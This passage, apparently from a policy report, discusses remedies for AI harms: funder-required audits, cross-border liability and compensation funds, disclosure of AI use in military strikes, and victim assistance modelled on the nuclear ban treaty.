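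Spending plans suggest the gap will persist. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028 and assigns less than 0.5 percent of it (under $21 million) to oversight and governance.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage comes from a lack of demand rather than skill, and that development banks and foundations could create the demand by making independent audits a condition of funding. As a precedent, the Inter-American Development Bank adopted as a standing tool an ethics screening that Eticas had designed for AI projects during the pandemic. Funders would also have to require publication, since the audits of the child-welfare system and of a job-matching algorithm with more than 25,000 registered job seekers were never published.

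The main objection is that the condition would miss the most dangerous systems. Armies and police forces rarely buy their tools with development money, so it would not have covered Kampala's cameras or Lavender. Governments could also resent foreign lenders who impose checks that many rich states do not impose on themselves. Audits would probably do the most good in health and welfare, where the funders have leverage and the systems affect millions of people.

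### Liability across borders

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) starts from the problem that most liability law applies only within national borders, while AI supply chains cross them. If a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on Llama, a freely available model from the American company Meta, and the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company may be liable, but it is unsettled whether Meta is too.

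From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The EU never adopted a companion directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. The product rules apply to products sold in the EU, so they do not help the chatbot's users in Southeast Asia.

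Tran looks for models in other fields where harm crosses borders. Treaties on nuclear power stations make the operator liable without proof of fault, and some vaccine programmes pay injured people from a common fund. A similar scheme for AI could require developers to pay into a fund that compensates people in any country, so a Kenyan family would not need to hire an American lawyer.

Tran concedes the strongest objection, that governments competing over AI are unlikely to burden their own companies. Supporters would also have to explain why public money should insure a private product when its public benefit is less clear than that of vaccines or electricity. The nuclear treaties exclude damage caused by armed conflict, and governments would almost certainly demand the same exclusion for AI. A fund could then help people harmed by chatbots or medical software, but not families in Minab or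 Gaza.

### Disclosure of AI use in strikes

Armies could record which software contributed to each strike and disclose it when they investigate civilian deaths. Congress could add this information to the yearly report on civilian casualties that it has required from the American military since 2018.

Commanders object that the answers would teach an enemy how to avoid detection. Delaying disclosure would address much of that concern, as would giving the full record to an independent inspector and only a summary to the family. A more practical difficulty is that AI will soon have played some part in nearly every strike, so a yes or no about its use will be uninformative. Useful disclosure would have to cover what the software recommended, how old its data was and how long the reviewer spent on the recommendation. Armies have an interest in disclosing this if they are confident in their checks,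 but a strong reason to refuse if they skip them.

### Victim assistance on the model of the nuclear ban treaty

The UN's 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons takes a different approach to remedy. Article 6 requires each member to provide medical care, rehabilitation, and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction who were harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to provide for their social and economic inclusion. Members must also work to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 requires other members to contribute if they can, and makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting the affected states.

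If this were applied to AI, victims would not have to find a court with jurisdiction, prove fault or obtain secret records, which are the obstacles that defeat lawsuits. They could also receive help while governments were still arguing about blame.

One difficulty is deciding who qualifies for help. Radiation exposure can be measured, at least roughly, but a bomb does the same damage whether an analyst or a program picked the house. The sensible solution is to help every civilian injured in a strike, as the cluster-bomb treaty does for victims of that weapon, so that eligibility doesn't depend on whether AI was used.

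The larger objection is that Article 6 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons puts the first duty to help victims on the state where they live. An equivalent for AI would make Somalia care for people whom American strikes injured there. Article 7 is supposed to correct this, but none of the more than 70 states that have joined the treaty has nuclear weapons. The Marshall Islands voted for the treaty in 2017 but had not joined by 2025, reportedly in part because its government objected to taking on a burden that the United States had created.
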